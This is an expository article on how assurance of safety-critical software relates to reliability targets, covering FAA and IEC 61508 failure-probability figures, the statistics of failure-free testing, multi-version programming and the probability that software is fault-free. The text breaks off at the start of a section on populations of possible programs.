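# From justified belief in a system's correctness to a probability of failure

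## What an assurance case argues and what a reliability target demands

Safety assurance is the part of engineering that gives people good reason to believe a system will do what they need and will not hurt anyone. It matters most where a mistake can kill, as in flight controls, reactor shutdown systems, pacemakers and car brakes. All of these now rely heavily on software, and regulators commonly want to see the reasons for that belief before a system goes into service.

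Engineers mostly offer evidence that the software is correct, but regulators set the target as a frequency, such as a maximum number of dangerous failures per hour of flight or per thousand emergencies. A program with no defects never fails, but one with a defect might fail daily or once a century, and it isn't obvious how to tell which from evidence of correctness. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, a research institute in California, calls this a "conundrum" in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011). Much of the work on the problem is by him or his collaborators.

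### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system has a stated property. When the property is safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. The claim is the statement they want others to accept. The evidence can include test results, mathematical proofs about the code or records of reviews. The argument explains why this evidence is enough to support the claim. It normally uses intermediate subclaims, because a claim such as "this system is safe" doesn't follow directly from test logs.

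*Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) gives a toy example. The top claim is that a system is correct. It is supported by a subclaim that the developers have tested the system adequately. Two pieces of evidence support the subclaim: the test results, and a description of how the developers chose the tests and how well those tests cover the system's behaviour. A third piece of evidence, the version records, supports the top claim directly. It is needed because the developers might have tested an earlier build than the one they shipped. Real cases have the same structure but are huge, and testing alone can require dozens of pieces of evidence.

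Some industries don't write the argument down. Civil aviation works mostly from standards, which list the evidence a developer should produce. Rushby suggests that a standard is in effect a generic safety case whose argument took place in the drafting committee and was never recorded. A standard draws on a lot of accumulated experience, whereas a one-off safety case can be bad. After a Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, for example, an independent review found its safety case worthless. But with a standard, an engineer often cannot look up what a required piece of evidence is for.

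### Why a deterministic program has a failure probability

A fault is a defect in the requirements, design or implementation that can cause a failure. A failure is an event during operation in which the system violates a safety requirement. A system can contain a fault for as long as it is in service and never fail.

Rushby (2013), in *The Challenge of High-Assurance Software*, describes a case where the fault did show up in operation. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power on two engines, and the crew found some of its fuel tanks critically low. Two computers managed the fuel, each with a backup, and whichever appeared healthier was in control. That day both had fault indications, and the one judged healthier could not send its commands. The backups stayed off because the main computers had not both reported that they had failed. The crew declared an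 emergency and landed at Amsterdam. Rushby classes the software as correct in the sense that it met its requirements, which were themselves flawed.

Nothing in that software was random. A fault that leads to failure will do so whenever the same circumstances come up, and software does not wear out as a valve does, so it is tempting to conclude that a "probability of software failure" makes no sense. But the circumstances do arrive by chance. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs or demands that a system meets in use. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that the system fails on one demand drawn at random from that profile. If p(x) is the probability of meeting demand x, then

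pfd = the sum of p(x) over all demands x on which the program fails.

Suppose a reactor shutdown program has a single fault, which causes a failure only when two particular sensors disagree while coolant pressure is falling. If one emergency in 10,000 meets those conditions, the program's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 10^-4. In a plant with worse sensors, where one emergency in 100 meets them, the same program has a pfd of 10^-2. The pfd therefore depends on how the program is used as well as on its code. For systems that run continuously, such as flight controls, engineers usually use a failure rate instead, which is the expected number of failures per hour of operation.

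### Where the targets come from

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ranks the things that can go wrong with an airliner's systems, which it calls "failure conditions", by severity. The worst are catastrophic, meaning multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the airplane. The FAA's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), repeats the rule that these must be "extremely improbable", which it defines as not anticipated to occur in the total operational life of all airplanes of a given type. When applicants use numbers, this means an average probability on the order of 10^-9 per flight hour or less. The corresponding figures are 10^-7 for hazardous conditions, 10^-5 for major ones and 10^-3 for minor ones.

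One in a billion hours looks like a number somebody picked for its roundness. There is some arithmetic behind it, though, which Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, sets out for an imaginary fleet:

- 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about 10^7 flight hours.
- 10 subsystems with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions each make 100 conditions.
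- If the fleet is to get through its life without any of them, each condition has a budget of about 1/(10^7 × 100) = 10^-9 per hour.

The budget is less strict than it sounds. A single condition at exactly 10^-9 has a one in a hundred chance of occurring during the fleet's life, which reasonably fits "not anticipated". But with a hundred such conditions, the expected number of occurrences is one, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%.

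The derivation in the FAA's own history starts from the accident record instead. In the 1960s, when British regulators were certifying Concorde, they estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that about a tenth of these came from the design of aircraft systems. That gave a ceiling of 10^-7 per hour for all catastrophic system failures combined. Checking the sum over every hazard proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10^-9 per hour. Both derivations depend on the same guess of a hundred conditions.

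Rushby points out that recent fleets are larger than the one in the example, with thousands of aircraft of a single type that fly more hours a year and stay in service longer. The FAA has still kept the Concorde values because it considers the safety achieved in service acceptable. It adds that the values are not accident-rate goals.

Outside aviation a common reference is IEC 61508, a standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems that the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 1997. According to Ladkin (2008), Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses it to judge whether a system's risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", as English law requires. The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). A data sheet from the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs gives the bands for functions that face at most one demand a year:

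| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 |
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 |

Functions that are called on more often are measured in failures per hour. Suppose a plant needs an emergency shutdown once in ten years, and its owners will tolerate an accident from a failed shutdown once in 20,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail on no more than one demand in 2,000, a pfd of 5 × 10^-4, which is in SIL 3.

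### Two meanings of probability

All these targets are frequencies. A probability in this sense is the share of cases in which something happens over a long run. Probability can also mean a degree of belief, which is how strongly a person believes something given what they know.

Rushby uses a coin to separate two kinds of uncertainty that go with these meanings. Someone who knows the exact probability p that a coin lands heads still cannot predict the next toss. A hundred tosses of a fair coin will usually give between 40 and 60 heads, and further study cannot narrow that range. This is aleatory uncertainty, the chance in the world that remains even when every parameter of the model is known. A real coin may be bent, so there may also be doubt about p. This is epistemic uncertainty, or doubt about the world, and evidence reduces it. For a coin that is close to fair, a hundred tosses give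 an estimate of p to within about 0.1, and ten thousand to within about 0.01. Learning how the mint made the coin may also help.

Here p is a frequency, whereas the 90% in "I am 90% sure that this coin is fair" is a degree of belief. The coin is either fair or not, so the 90% doesn't describe how often any result would occur in repeated tosses.

A program's pfd corresponds to p, and the claim "this program is correct" corresponds to "this coin is fair". An assurance case can produce confidence, an assessor's degree of belief that a claim is true, but a reliability target limits a frequency. An assessor who has read the case and is 95% sure that the program is correct still needs a further step to get a pfd, or even a bound on one.

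### The gap in aviation software

Aviation shows the problem most clearly because its standards put the two scales almost side by side. The main guidance on assuring airborne software is DO-178C, issued in 2011 by the US standards body RTCA. It assigns software to a level based on the worst failure condition the software could cause, and sets objectives for each level. *Evaluating The Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) pairs the number of objectives with the probabilities for the matching severities. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, developed much of the theory of software reliability behind this work. The "With independence" column, from Rushby, counts the objectives that people independent of the developers must check.

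| Software level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | With independence | Paired probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | 10^-3 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | 10^-5 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | 10^-7 |
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | 10^-9 |

Going from Level B to Level A adds two objectives and twelve more independent checks, while the tolerable failure probability drops a hundredfold. It is hard to see why those additions would make failure a hundred times less likely.

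Nothing in DO-178C derives a failure rate of 10^-7 or 10^-9 from its objectives. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, lists the ten tables into which the standard groups them. The tables cover planning; development; verification of requirements, design and code; testing; checks on the verification itself; configuration management; quality assurance; and liaison with the certifying authority. Nearly all of the objectives concern whether the software correctly implements its requirements, or whether the records showing this can be trusted. Software reliability models, which do deal with failure rates, appear only in a late section on alternative methods.

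Even the testing does not suit this purpose. In the previous edition, DO-178B, Level A had 66 objectives and Level B had 65, and Rushby identifies the difference as a stricter rule for test coverage. Suppose a line of code acts only if conditions A and B both hold. At Level B, the tests had to make the whole decision come out true once and false once, which takes two tests. At Level A, they also had to show that A alone and B alone can each change the outcome, which takes three in total. The third test may well catch a mistake, but developers do not draw these tests from the operational profile, so the results do not estimate how often the software will fail in use. Tests that do follow the profile can measure a pfd directly, though not one anywhere near 10^-9. Rushby extends his complaint to most software certification standards, which he says concentrate on making software correct because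 nobody can measure such small failure rates.

The pairing of levels with probabilities is common in the industry. For example, Rapita Systems, which publishes a handbook on DO-178C, prints failure rates next to the levels in its summary table. Current FAA guidance ties both probabilities and the rigour of development assurance to the severity of failure conditions, but it gives the software levels no probabilities of their own. The table above therefore links levels to probabilities only through severity. The link is weakest for minor conditions, because the FAA asks for no quantitative analysis of them and prints the 10^-3 range only as a reference. For the most severe conditions, a calculated probability of 10^-9 does not satisfy the FAA if experience shows that the failure condition can happen.

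A certification engineer could go further and deny that there is a gap, arguing that software was never required to meet 10^-9. The numerical analysis is for "statistically controllable" hazards, and applicants build it up from the failure rates of components. Development assurance separately addresses mistakes in requirements, design and code. The FAA defines its purpose as establishing "to an adequate level of confidence" that developers have found and corrected such errors.

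This seems right as an account of the paperwork, but the problem remains. The FAA defines a failure condition as one that failures *or errors* cause or contribute to, and a catastrophic one must be extremely improbable whatever its cause. If a fault in the flight control software can bring the aircraft down, someone has to be justified in not anticipating that over the life of the fleet, which is already a claim about how often it happens. Suppose "not anticipated" means a 99% chance of no occurrence in 10^7 flight hours. If the software fails at a constant rate, that rate has to be about 10^-9 per hour, so the requirement still implies this number even though the software standard doesn't include it.

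The extra objectives plausibly do provide confidence, as the FAA's wording suggests. Rushby and colleagues argue that this should be confidence that the software contains no faults at all, which lets them connect it to a probability of failure.

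## Checking that a failure probability is defined and what testing alone can show

Confidence in a system can be turned into a probability of failure only if the system has such a probability. The sum that defines a probability of failure on demand (pfd) assumes that demands arrive at random from a fixed profile and that the program starts afresh on each one. Plenty of software doesn't meet these assumptions. When a program does, an assessor can run it on realistic demands and count the failures, which works well for modest targets but not for 10^-9 per hour.

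### When a program has a pfd

Each toss of a coin has two possible results and the same chance of heads, whatever the results of earlier tosses. Statisticians call a series of such trials a Bernoulli process. If a program's successes and failures on successive demands form a Bernoulli process, a single number describes them, the probability of failure on demand (pfd).

IEC 61508 has an annex on estimating software reliability in this way. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, found it sparse and sometimes misleading, and set out what an assessor has to establish first. The main conditions are:

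- The assessor can state the operational profile, and the test demands follow the same distribution as the demands in use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist on "identical", not merely similar.
- Each result is independent of earlier ones. In practice, the program starts every demand from the same known state, so nothing left over in memory can affect the outcome.
- The chance of failure stays constant. Nobody changes the software, or the hardware it runs on, while the count is going on.
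- Someone recognises every failure, including any that another failure hides, and raises no false alarms.

A program that starts from a known state can still use memory. For example, a program that detects a temperature rising too fast has to store earlier readings, but it can still qualify if the assessor treats the entire sequence of readings since the last reset as one input.

Ladkin's *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (2022) describes a simplified reactor shutdown device that meets the conditions. A signal line goes high when the reactor is in an abnormal state, and if it stays high for a set time, the device must send a shutdown command. The device then resets all its memory to zero before it resumes monitoring. Each demand therefore has a fixed starting state, a trigger and a result that is plainly a success or a failure. Unwanted shutdowns must be measured separately,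 as failures per hour, because no demand triggers them. The Poisson process, the continuous-time version of the Bernoulli process, is the model for these failures and for those of software that runs continuously.

### The dispute over whether software qualifies

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject most of this. They call the Bernoulli model "fundamentally flawed" for software, because the chance of success is rarely the same at every execution. Tudor had already told Littlewood in a 2015 mailing-list thread, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, that software does not have a "reliability" at all. Ladkin's paper replies to Daniels and Tudor, as does a letter by Littlewood and Strigini (2022), *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*.

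The strongest example in the attack is a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs, and gives a wrong output when the counter passes 65,535 and wraps round to zero. The program succeeds 65,535 times and then is certain to fail. This example does affect the mathematics, because each result depends on how many runs came before. Ladkin agrees that these runs are not a Bernoulli process and thinks the point is hardly subtle. The usual remedy is to reset the memory before each demand. If that isn't possible, everything between two resets can count as one long trial, though years of operation may then yield only a handful of trials.

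The leap-year example is weaker. A program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would run for 35,040 hours without failing and then fail the next day. Daniels and Tudor say this record would have given high confidence that the software was correct. Littlewood and Strigini call this a textbook mistake, because the date is an input and the test never sampled the dates on which the program would later run. The mathematics would not have justified that confidence anyway. At the 99% level, 35,040 failure-free hours rule out only failure rates above about 1.3 × 10^-4 per hour, or one failure in ten months, and a rate of one failure every four years is well below that limit. The error is therefore careless use of the mathematics. The practical worry behind the example is still sound, because an assessor cannot sample an input that nobody knows about.

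Daniels and Tudor also object to adding up hours across copies. They argue that a million copies that each run for an hour give no confidence that one copy will run for two. Ladkin replies that a million trials on one copy and one trial on each of a million copies are the same Bernoulli process, or very nearly. This is right for a shutdown device that resets after every demand, but seems unjustified for software that runs continuously. A program that slowly uses up its memory could pass every one-hour run and always crash in the second hour. Its failure rate would rise with time since start-up, so the assumption of a constant rate would be false.

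Two other objections, about hidden features and clustered defects, are weaker. Hidden features such as maintenance modes matter only through the inputs that trigger them. If those inputs occur at random in operation, they belong to the profile like any others, though the model has a problem if an attacker chooses them. The tendency of defects to cluster in a few components makes no difference to a pfd, because the pfd is the total probability of the demands on which the program fails, wherever in the code the causes are.

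The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Daniels and Tudor concede that the model might suit a software interlock with no stored state. Such an interlock is close to Littlewood and Strigini's main example, reactor protection systems, where demands may come a year apart and one result can hardly influence the next. Ladkin agrees that nobody should just take a number of demands from the IEC annex and apply it. All of them accept that testing cannot demonstrate 10^-9. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, had already taken the middle position that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case.

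Their main disagreement is about what to rely on instead. Daniels and Tudor favour development standards and formal proof. They point to nearly 30 years in which no airliner was lost in passenger service because software failed to implement its requirements correctly. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is itself a statistical argument, loosely stated. Ladkin adds that refusing to count operating experience as evidence has drawbacks, and gives the example of a colleague's company that makes industrial sensors. Their software has not failed in decades, but it is older than the standard. A strict reading of the standard would require the company to replace it with new code that has no record.

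Despite this dispute, the model remains valid for systems that meet its conditions, but anyone who wants to use the resulting number has to show that their system meets them.

### How many demands without a failure

Suppose they do hold, and a program handles n demands without failing. If its pfd were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)^n. An assessor who wants that chance to be no more than α needs

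(1 − p)^n ≤ α, and therefore n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p).

The inequality reverses because ln(1 − p) is negative. For a pfd of 10^-3 at 99% confidence, α is 0.01 and the formula gives 4,603 demands. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so n is about 4.6/p at 99% confidence and 3/p at 95%. Claiming a pfd ten times lower therefore takes about ten times as many demands.

| Claimed pfd, at most | Failure-free demands for 99% | For 95% |
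|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 459 | 299 |
| 10^-3 | 4,603 | 2,995 |
| 10^-4 | 46,050 | 29,956 |
| 10^-5 | 460,515 | 299,572 |

Numbers like these are achievable for some systems. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) discusses the protection software at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. When the regulator assessed the software, the available tests were intensive but not statistically representative of operational demands, so they could not be used to derive a pfd. Experts judged that the evidence as a whole supported a pfd of 10^-3, which turned out to be enough for the plant, but not the original target of 10^-4. According to Littlewood and Strigini, statistical tests run after licensing eventually demonstrated 10^-3 with high confidence.

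The rule does not allow for repairs. If the program fails on demand 4,000 and the developers fix it, the count goes back to zero, because the fix may have introduced a worse fault. Littlewood advises treating the repaired program as a new one. An assessor could in principle leave the fault in place and continue testing, though few people would want to leave a known fault in a reactor's protection system. With one failure allowed, the requirement rises from about 4,600 demands to about 6,600.

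The 99% means that a program with a pfd worse than 10^-3 would pass the test less than one time in a hundred. An assessor's degree of belief about this particular program also depends on what they believed before the test.

### An even chance of as many again

A prior is the probability distribution that an assessor holds over the possible values of the pfd before seeing the results. Someone with no idea at all might use a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. To take account of n successes, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by (1 − p)^n. Rescaling the result so that the total probability is one gives the density

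(n + 1)(1 − p)^n.

The chance of m further successes is the average of (1 − p)^m over this density:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^m (n + 1)(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

With m equal to n, this is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or just over half. After 4,603 demands without a failure, the assessor should therefore give roughly even odds that the next 4,603 will also be free of failures. They can be 99% sure of no failure for only the next 46 demands. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes the same argument for continuous operation: a system that has run for t hours without failing has about a 50:50 chance of running for another t hours without failing.

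The uniform prior gives nearly the same answer as the zero-failure rule. Belief that the pfd is at most 10^-3 reaches 99% after 4,602 demands without a failure, one fewer than in the table. But a uniform prior is an odd belief to hold about safety software, since it puts the expected pfd at one half before testing begins. Other priors give a higher probability of meeting this bound, especially those that assign some probability to the program never failing.

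### Why 10^-9 is out of reach

A system that fails at a rate of 10^-9 per hour would run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, on average before its first failure. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the same figure for testing ten copies at once against a stricter target, a 10^-9 chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. Testing a single copy would take 1.14 million years.

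Even these figures are optimistic, because waiting for one failure is a poor basis for a conclusion. At 99% confidence, the zero-failure rule requires 4.6 × 10^9 failure-free hours, or about 525,000 years, to support a rate of 10^-9 per hour. Rushby's imaginary fleet flies only 10^7 hours in its lifetime. If it had no failures in that time, the record would support a rate of about 4.6 × 10^-7 per hour.

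Testing faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If each test takes a tenth of a second and the system gets one input a month, Butler and Finelli calculate an expected test time of 16 days for their target. At one input an hour, the expected time rises to 32 years. Flight controls take ten or more inputs a second, so these tests could not run faster than real time.

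Another approach is to fit a "reliability growth" model to the history of debugging and extrapolate how reliability improves as developers remove faults. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to six experimental programs and estimated that finding just the last fault that had to be removed to reach the target would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood explains that returns diminish because faults that cause frequent failures tend to be removed first, so later ones take longer to find and removing them improves reliability less. In one command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years.

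### Multiplying the failure rates of separate versions

Hardware engineers reach very small failure probabilities by multiplying larger ones, which works for software only if the failures are independent. Suppose three teams write a program to the same specification, all three versions run together, and a majority vote decides the output. Suppose also that each version fails on one execution in a million, a rate high enough to check easily by testing. If the versions fail independently, at least two fail together with a probability of about 3 × (10^-6)^2, or 3 × 10^-12. At one execution a second, that is about 10^-8 per hour. Butler and Finelli point out that without independence, the hourly probability could be anywhere between zero and about 10^-2.

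In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, each write a Pascal program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Finally, the researchers ran every program on a million random cases and compared its outputs with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million.

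The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But as many as eight failed together on some inputs. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million cases. They did so on 1,255, according to a blog post, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

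The post also reports a 2026 replication in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had AI coding agents from five vendors write 69 programs to the original specification. The acceptance test eliminated 21 of them. Among the rest, the researchers observed 426 joint failures in the Pascal programs (6 expected if failures were independent), 424 in the Python programs (57 expected) and 424 in the Rust programs (6 expected).

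Programmers make similar mistakes, but versions also fail together because some inputs are harder than others, a subtler cause that Littlewood describes. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version has a one in ten chance of failing on any hard input and never fails on the rest. A single version then fails on one input in 1,000, and multiplying two versions' failure rates gives a one in a million chance that both fail. But both fail on a hard input with probability 1/100, so the true chance is 0.01 × 0.01 = 10^-4, a hundred times higher, even though neither team influenced the other.

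Extra versions still help. Daniels and Tudor cite a 1997 analysis of the Knight and Leveson data by Les Hatton, who found that voting among three versions improved reliability by a factor of five to nine on average. The gain for a particular system is hard to know because it depends on how often its own versions fail together. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails at 10^-5 per hour and joint failures occur at 10^-7. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An assessor who took this as proof of independence would claim 3 × 10^-10, over 300 times too optimistic. A mistake in the shared specification will affect every version, however many there are.

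### Signs that the conditions fail

Assessors often have trouble deciding what counts as one demand. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client with about 10^8 failure-free hours on a real-time operating system. Those hours cannot represent future ones, although they seem more than enough for SIL 3. An operating system carries its state forward, so one trial has to run from boot-up to shut-down, and its input is everything that arrives in between. Such a sequence is very unlikely to occur twice. Even rebooting may not restore a known state. For example, they report that Linux deliberately leaves some memory uninitialised at start-up to supply its random-number generator.

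Hidden inputs are harder to find by reviewing documents. The developer of another program assured its assessors that the program did not depend on satellite positioning signals and had explicitly tried to avoid such a dependence. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

Any change in how software is used is also a reason to doubt that its past failure rate still applies. Ladkin and Littlewood imagine a customer whose inputs match the historical record exactly, except for an occasional combination that switches the software into maintenance mode. The software will then fail in service at a rate that could not have been predicted from the record. Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 rocket, where a change in operational profile from Ariane 4 had catastrophic effects on the software's behaviour. The profile of a machine-learned system may never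 become stable.

If the record contains failures, an assessor can check the model against it. In a Bernoulli process, the first failure comes on demand k with probability (1 − p)^(k−1) p. The gaps between failures therefore average 1/p, with a standard deviation of about the same size. Failures that bunch together, or become more frequent the longer the program runs, are evidence that the conditions do not hold.

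A record with no failures allows no such check, so the assessor has to establish the conditions from the design, by finding out what resets the memory and which inputs the code can read. They also need to know how anyone would have noticed a wrong output, because the record may show no failures only because nobody was checking for them.

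## Turning belief in correctness into a share of a population of systems

Since testing cannot demonstrate 10^-9, developers of critical software put much of their effort into finding and removing faults. An assessor cannot convert an estimate of how many faults remain into a failure rate, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Suppose one program has 20 faults, each of which causes a failure on one demand in a billion, while another has a single fault that causes a failure on one demand in a hundred. If no two of the 20 faults affect the same demand, the first program has a pfd of 2 × 10^-8, which is 500,000 times lower than the second program's pfd of 10^-2.

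Safety standards list development practices that are supposed to reduce faults. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) point out in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that, even if these practices do reduce faults, nobody has a scientific basis for claiming that a particular set of them brings the pfd below a given threshold. The number of faults determines the pfd only when it is zero, in which case the pfd is also exactly zero under any operational profile. Assessors can almost never be certain that a program has no faults, but they may be able to defend a probability that it has none, called the probability of fault-freeness, Pp. Many papers call it the probability of perfection, and call 1 − Pp the probability of non-perfection, or pnp.

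Practitioners already seem to think this way. In *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, Bertolino and Strigini (1998) report from their "admittedly limited" experience that people who build or approve life-critical software see an extra verification step as a way to raise the chance that the software has no dangerous defects, rather than to lower a bound on its failure rate.

### Fault-free and correct

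A program is correct, in the usual sense, if it meets its written requirements. It is fault-free if it contains nothing that could cause a safety failure in its intended use, and a mistake in the requirements can be such a fault. The 2005 fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 (registration G-VATL) shows why the difference matters.

The aircraft had plenty of fuel on board. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) explains in *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007) that the computer in charge had stopped moving fuel from the centre, trim and outer wing tanks to the inner tanks that supplied the engines. A separate device was monitoring the fuel levels and could have warned the crew, but the flight warning computer ignored it because its logic determined that at least one of the two main fuel computers was still working.

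Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, suggest a sensible reason for that logic. The main computers had more sensor data than the separate device, so ignoring the device while they worked would avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby trace the emergency to a flawed idea of how to judge a computer's health, which led to faulty requirements for both the fuel computers and the warning computer. Proving that the code met those requirements would not have kept fuel flowing to the engines.

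A program can also be fault-free without being correct. If a shutdown program writes its event log in the wrong format, it violates its specification, but this counts as a fault here only if the log affects safety. Excluding such mistakes makes a claim of fault-freeness easier to support. Bertolino and Strigini think the claim is plausible when a program can affect safety in only a few well-understood ways and rigorous checks or proofs have ruled those out.

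Different parties may still mean different things by a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a subcontractor who wants to show only that its software satisfies the specification in its contract, whether or not that specification is right. Littlewood and Rushby take the critical properties from the safety case for the whole system, because detailed requirements for a component are often wrong.

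### From doubt about faults to a probability of failure

Consider one demand drawn at random from the operational profile. The program that meets it is either fault-free or faulty, so by the rule of total probability

P(fails) = P(fails | fault-free) × Pp + P(fails | faulty) × (1 − Pp).

The vertical bar means "given that". A fault-free program never fails, so the first product is zero, which leaves

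P(fails) = P(fails | faulty) × (1 − Pp).

No probability exceeds one, so even if a faulty program failed on every demand,

P(fails) ≤ 1 − Pp.

Rushby gives this derivation and credits Littlewood with the idea of attaching a probability to perfection. The derivation works only for a property that rules out failure altogether. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a program is correct with respect to its specification, but one such specification in 50 contains a dangerous mistake. Then the bound on the probability of failure is about 0.03 rather than 0.01, because a program can meet a mistaken specification and still fail.

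The last inequality is very crude. To reach a bound of 10^-9 with it, an assessor would have to believe that no more than one program in a billion from this kind of development contains a fault. *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* (Rushby, 2013) considers whether probabilities of imperfection as low as 10^-7 or 10^-8 could explain the safety record of aircraft software, and finds even that unlikely.

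It is more useful to keep P(fails | faulty) and estimate it. Rushby's example is a reactor protection system that needs a pfd of 10^-4. Assessors have traditionally relied on testing alone to support that figure, which amounts to assuming that the software is faulty. If assurance work justified a 90% probability that the software is fault-free, testing would only have to support a pfd of 10^-3 for the case where it is faulty. By the zero-failure rule at 99% confidence, that takes about 4,600 failure-free demands instead of 46,000. An assessor can multiply the 10% probability of a fault by 10^-3 only if beliefs about the two figures are independent, or after allowing for the dependence between them.

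### Surviving a whole lifetime

For a system that will meet many demands, the chance of getting through all of them is often of more interest than the chance of failing on the next one. Write R(t) for the probability of no failure in t demands. A program can survive because it has no faults, or because it has some and none of the t demands triggers them:

R(t) = Pp + (1 − Pp) × P(no failure in t demands | faulty).

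The second term cannot be negative, so R(t) ≥ Pp for every t. Bertolino and Strigini draw this as a tree whose first branching is the development of the program, which produces either a fault-free or a faulty program. Each later demand adds branches only on the faulty side. A faulty program with a pfd of q survives t demands with probability (1 − q)^t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows, but the fault-free share does not change.

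Strigini and Povyakalo imagine a system that will meet 10,000 independent demands during its life. Its owners want to be 90% sure that the software will cause no accident. They could show that the pfd is at most 10^-5, since (1 − 10^-5)^10,000 is about 0.905. Showing this with 99% confidence would take roughly 460,000 failure-free test demands, or 46 lifetimes of use. They could instead show that Pp is at least 0.9, which gives the same assurance for any number of demands.

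The advantage grows with the number of demands, as in three cases from Bertolino and Strigini. The last column, calculated here from (1 − pfd)^t = 0.9, gives the pfd each system would need for a 90% chance of never failing in its lifetime.

| System | Demands in its lifetime | Chance of no failure if the pfd is 10^-7 | Pfd needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection: 2 demands a year for 30 years | 60 | 99.9994% | 1.8 × 10^-3 |
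| Flight-critical system: 400 aircraft, 300 flights a year each for 30 years | 3.6 × 10^6 | 70% | 2.9 × 10^-8 |
| Critical system in a car: 1 million cars, 300 trips a year each for 10 years | 3 × 10^9 | Almost zero | 3.5 × 10^-11 |

A Pp of 0.9 would be enough in every row. It helps little for the reactor, because testing can establish a pfd of 10^-3 anyway. For the aircraft and the car, no feasible amount of testing before service would be enough by itself.

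This helps only if a Pp of 0.9 is believable. Bertolino and Strigini think that large telephone exchanges and popular word processors have a negligible chance of being defect-free, but they find a high Pp plausible for, for example, a program of a few lines that compares a sensor reading with a threshold. Sizewell B's primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and according to Littlewood and Rushby nobody thought it plausible to claim that the software was correct. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have been possible to claim that its design contains no faults.

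A high Pp also doesn't limit how often the software fails if it does have a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo consider avionics software that is 90% likely to have no catastrophic fault. This arguably satisfies the rule that a catastrophic failure must be "not anticipated" in the life of the fleet. But software with such a fault might fail on 1% of flights, which would make the risk on the first flight 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. They expect regulators and the public to want some bound on the pfd of faulty software as well.

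Bertolino and Strigini give two real examples of bad luck. The Space Shuttle's software was first delivered with a bug that had more than a 1% chance of causing a synchronisation error at start-up, and the guidance system of the first Ariane 5 was certain to cause the loss of the mission. A modest amount of realistic testing would expose faults like these.

Another advantage of fault-freeness is that it doesn't depend on how often each demand occurs. Worse sensors made the pfd of the reactor shutdown program a hundred times higher, but they would not affect a fault-free program. An assessor can therefore apply a claim of fault-freeness to a new use if the range of possible demands and the required responses stay the same. Carmakers could use such claims, as Strigini and Povyakalo suggest, because their safety standard ISO 26262 provides for components developed separately from any particular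 vehicle.

### A draw from the programs that might have been written

A finished program either contains a fault or does not, so it isn't obvious how Pp could be a frequency. A particular coin is likewise either fair or not, but it comes from a mint, and the share of that mint's coins that are fair, say 90%, is a frequency.

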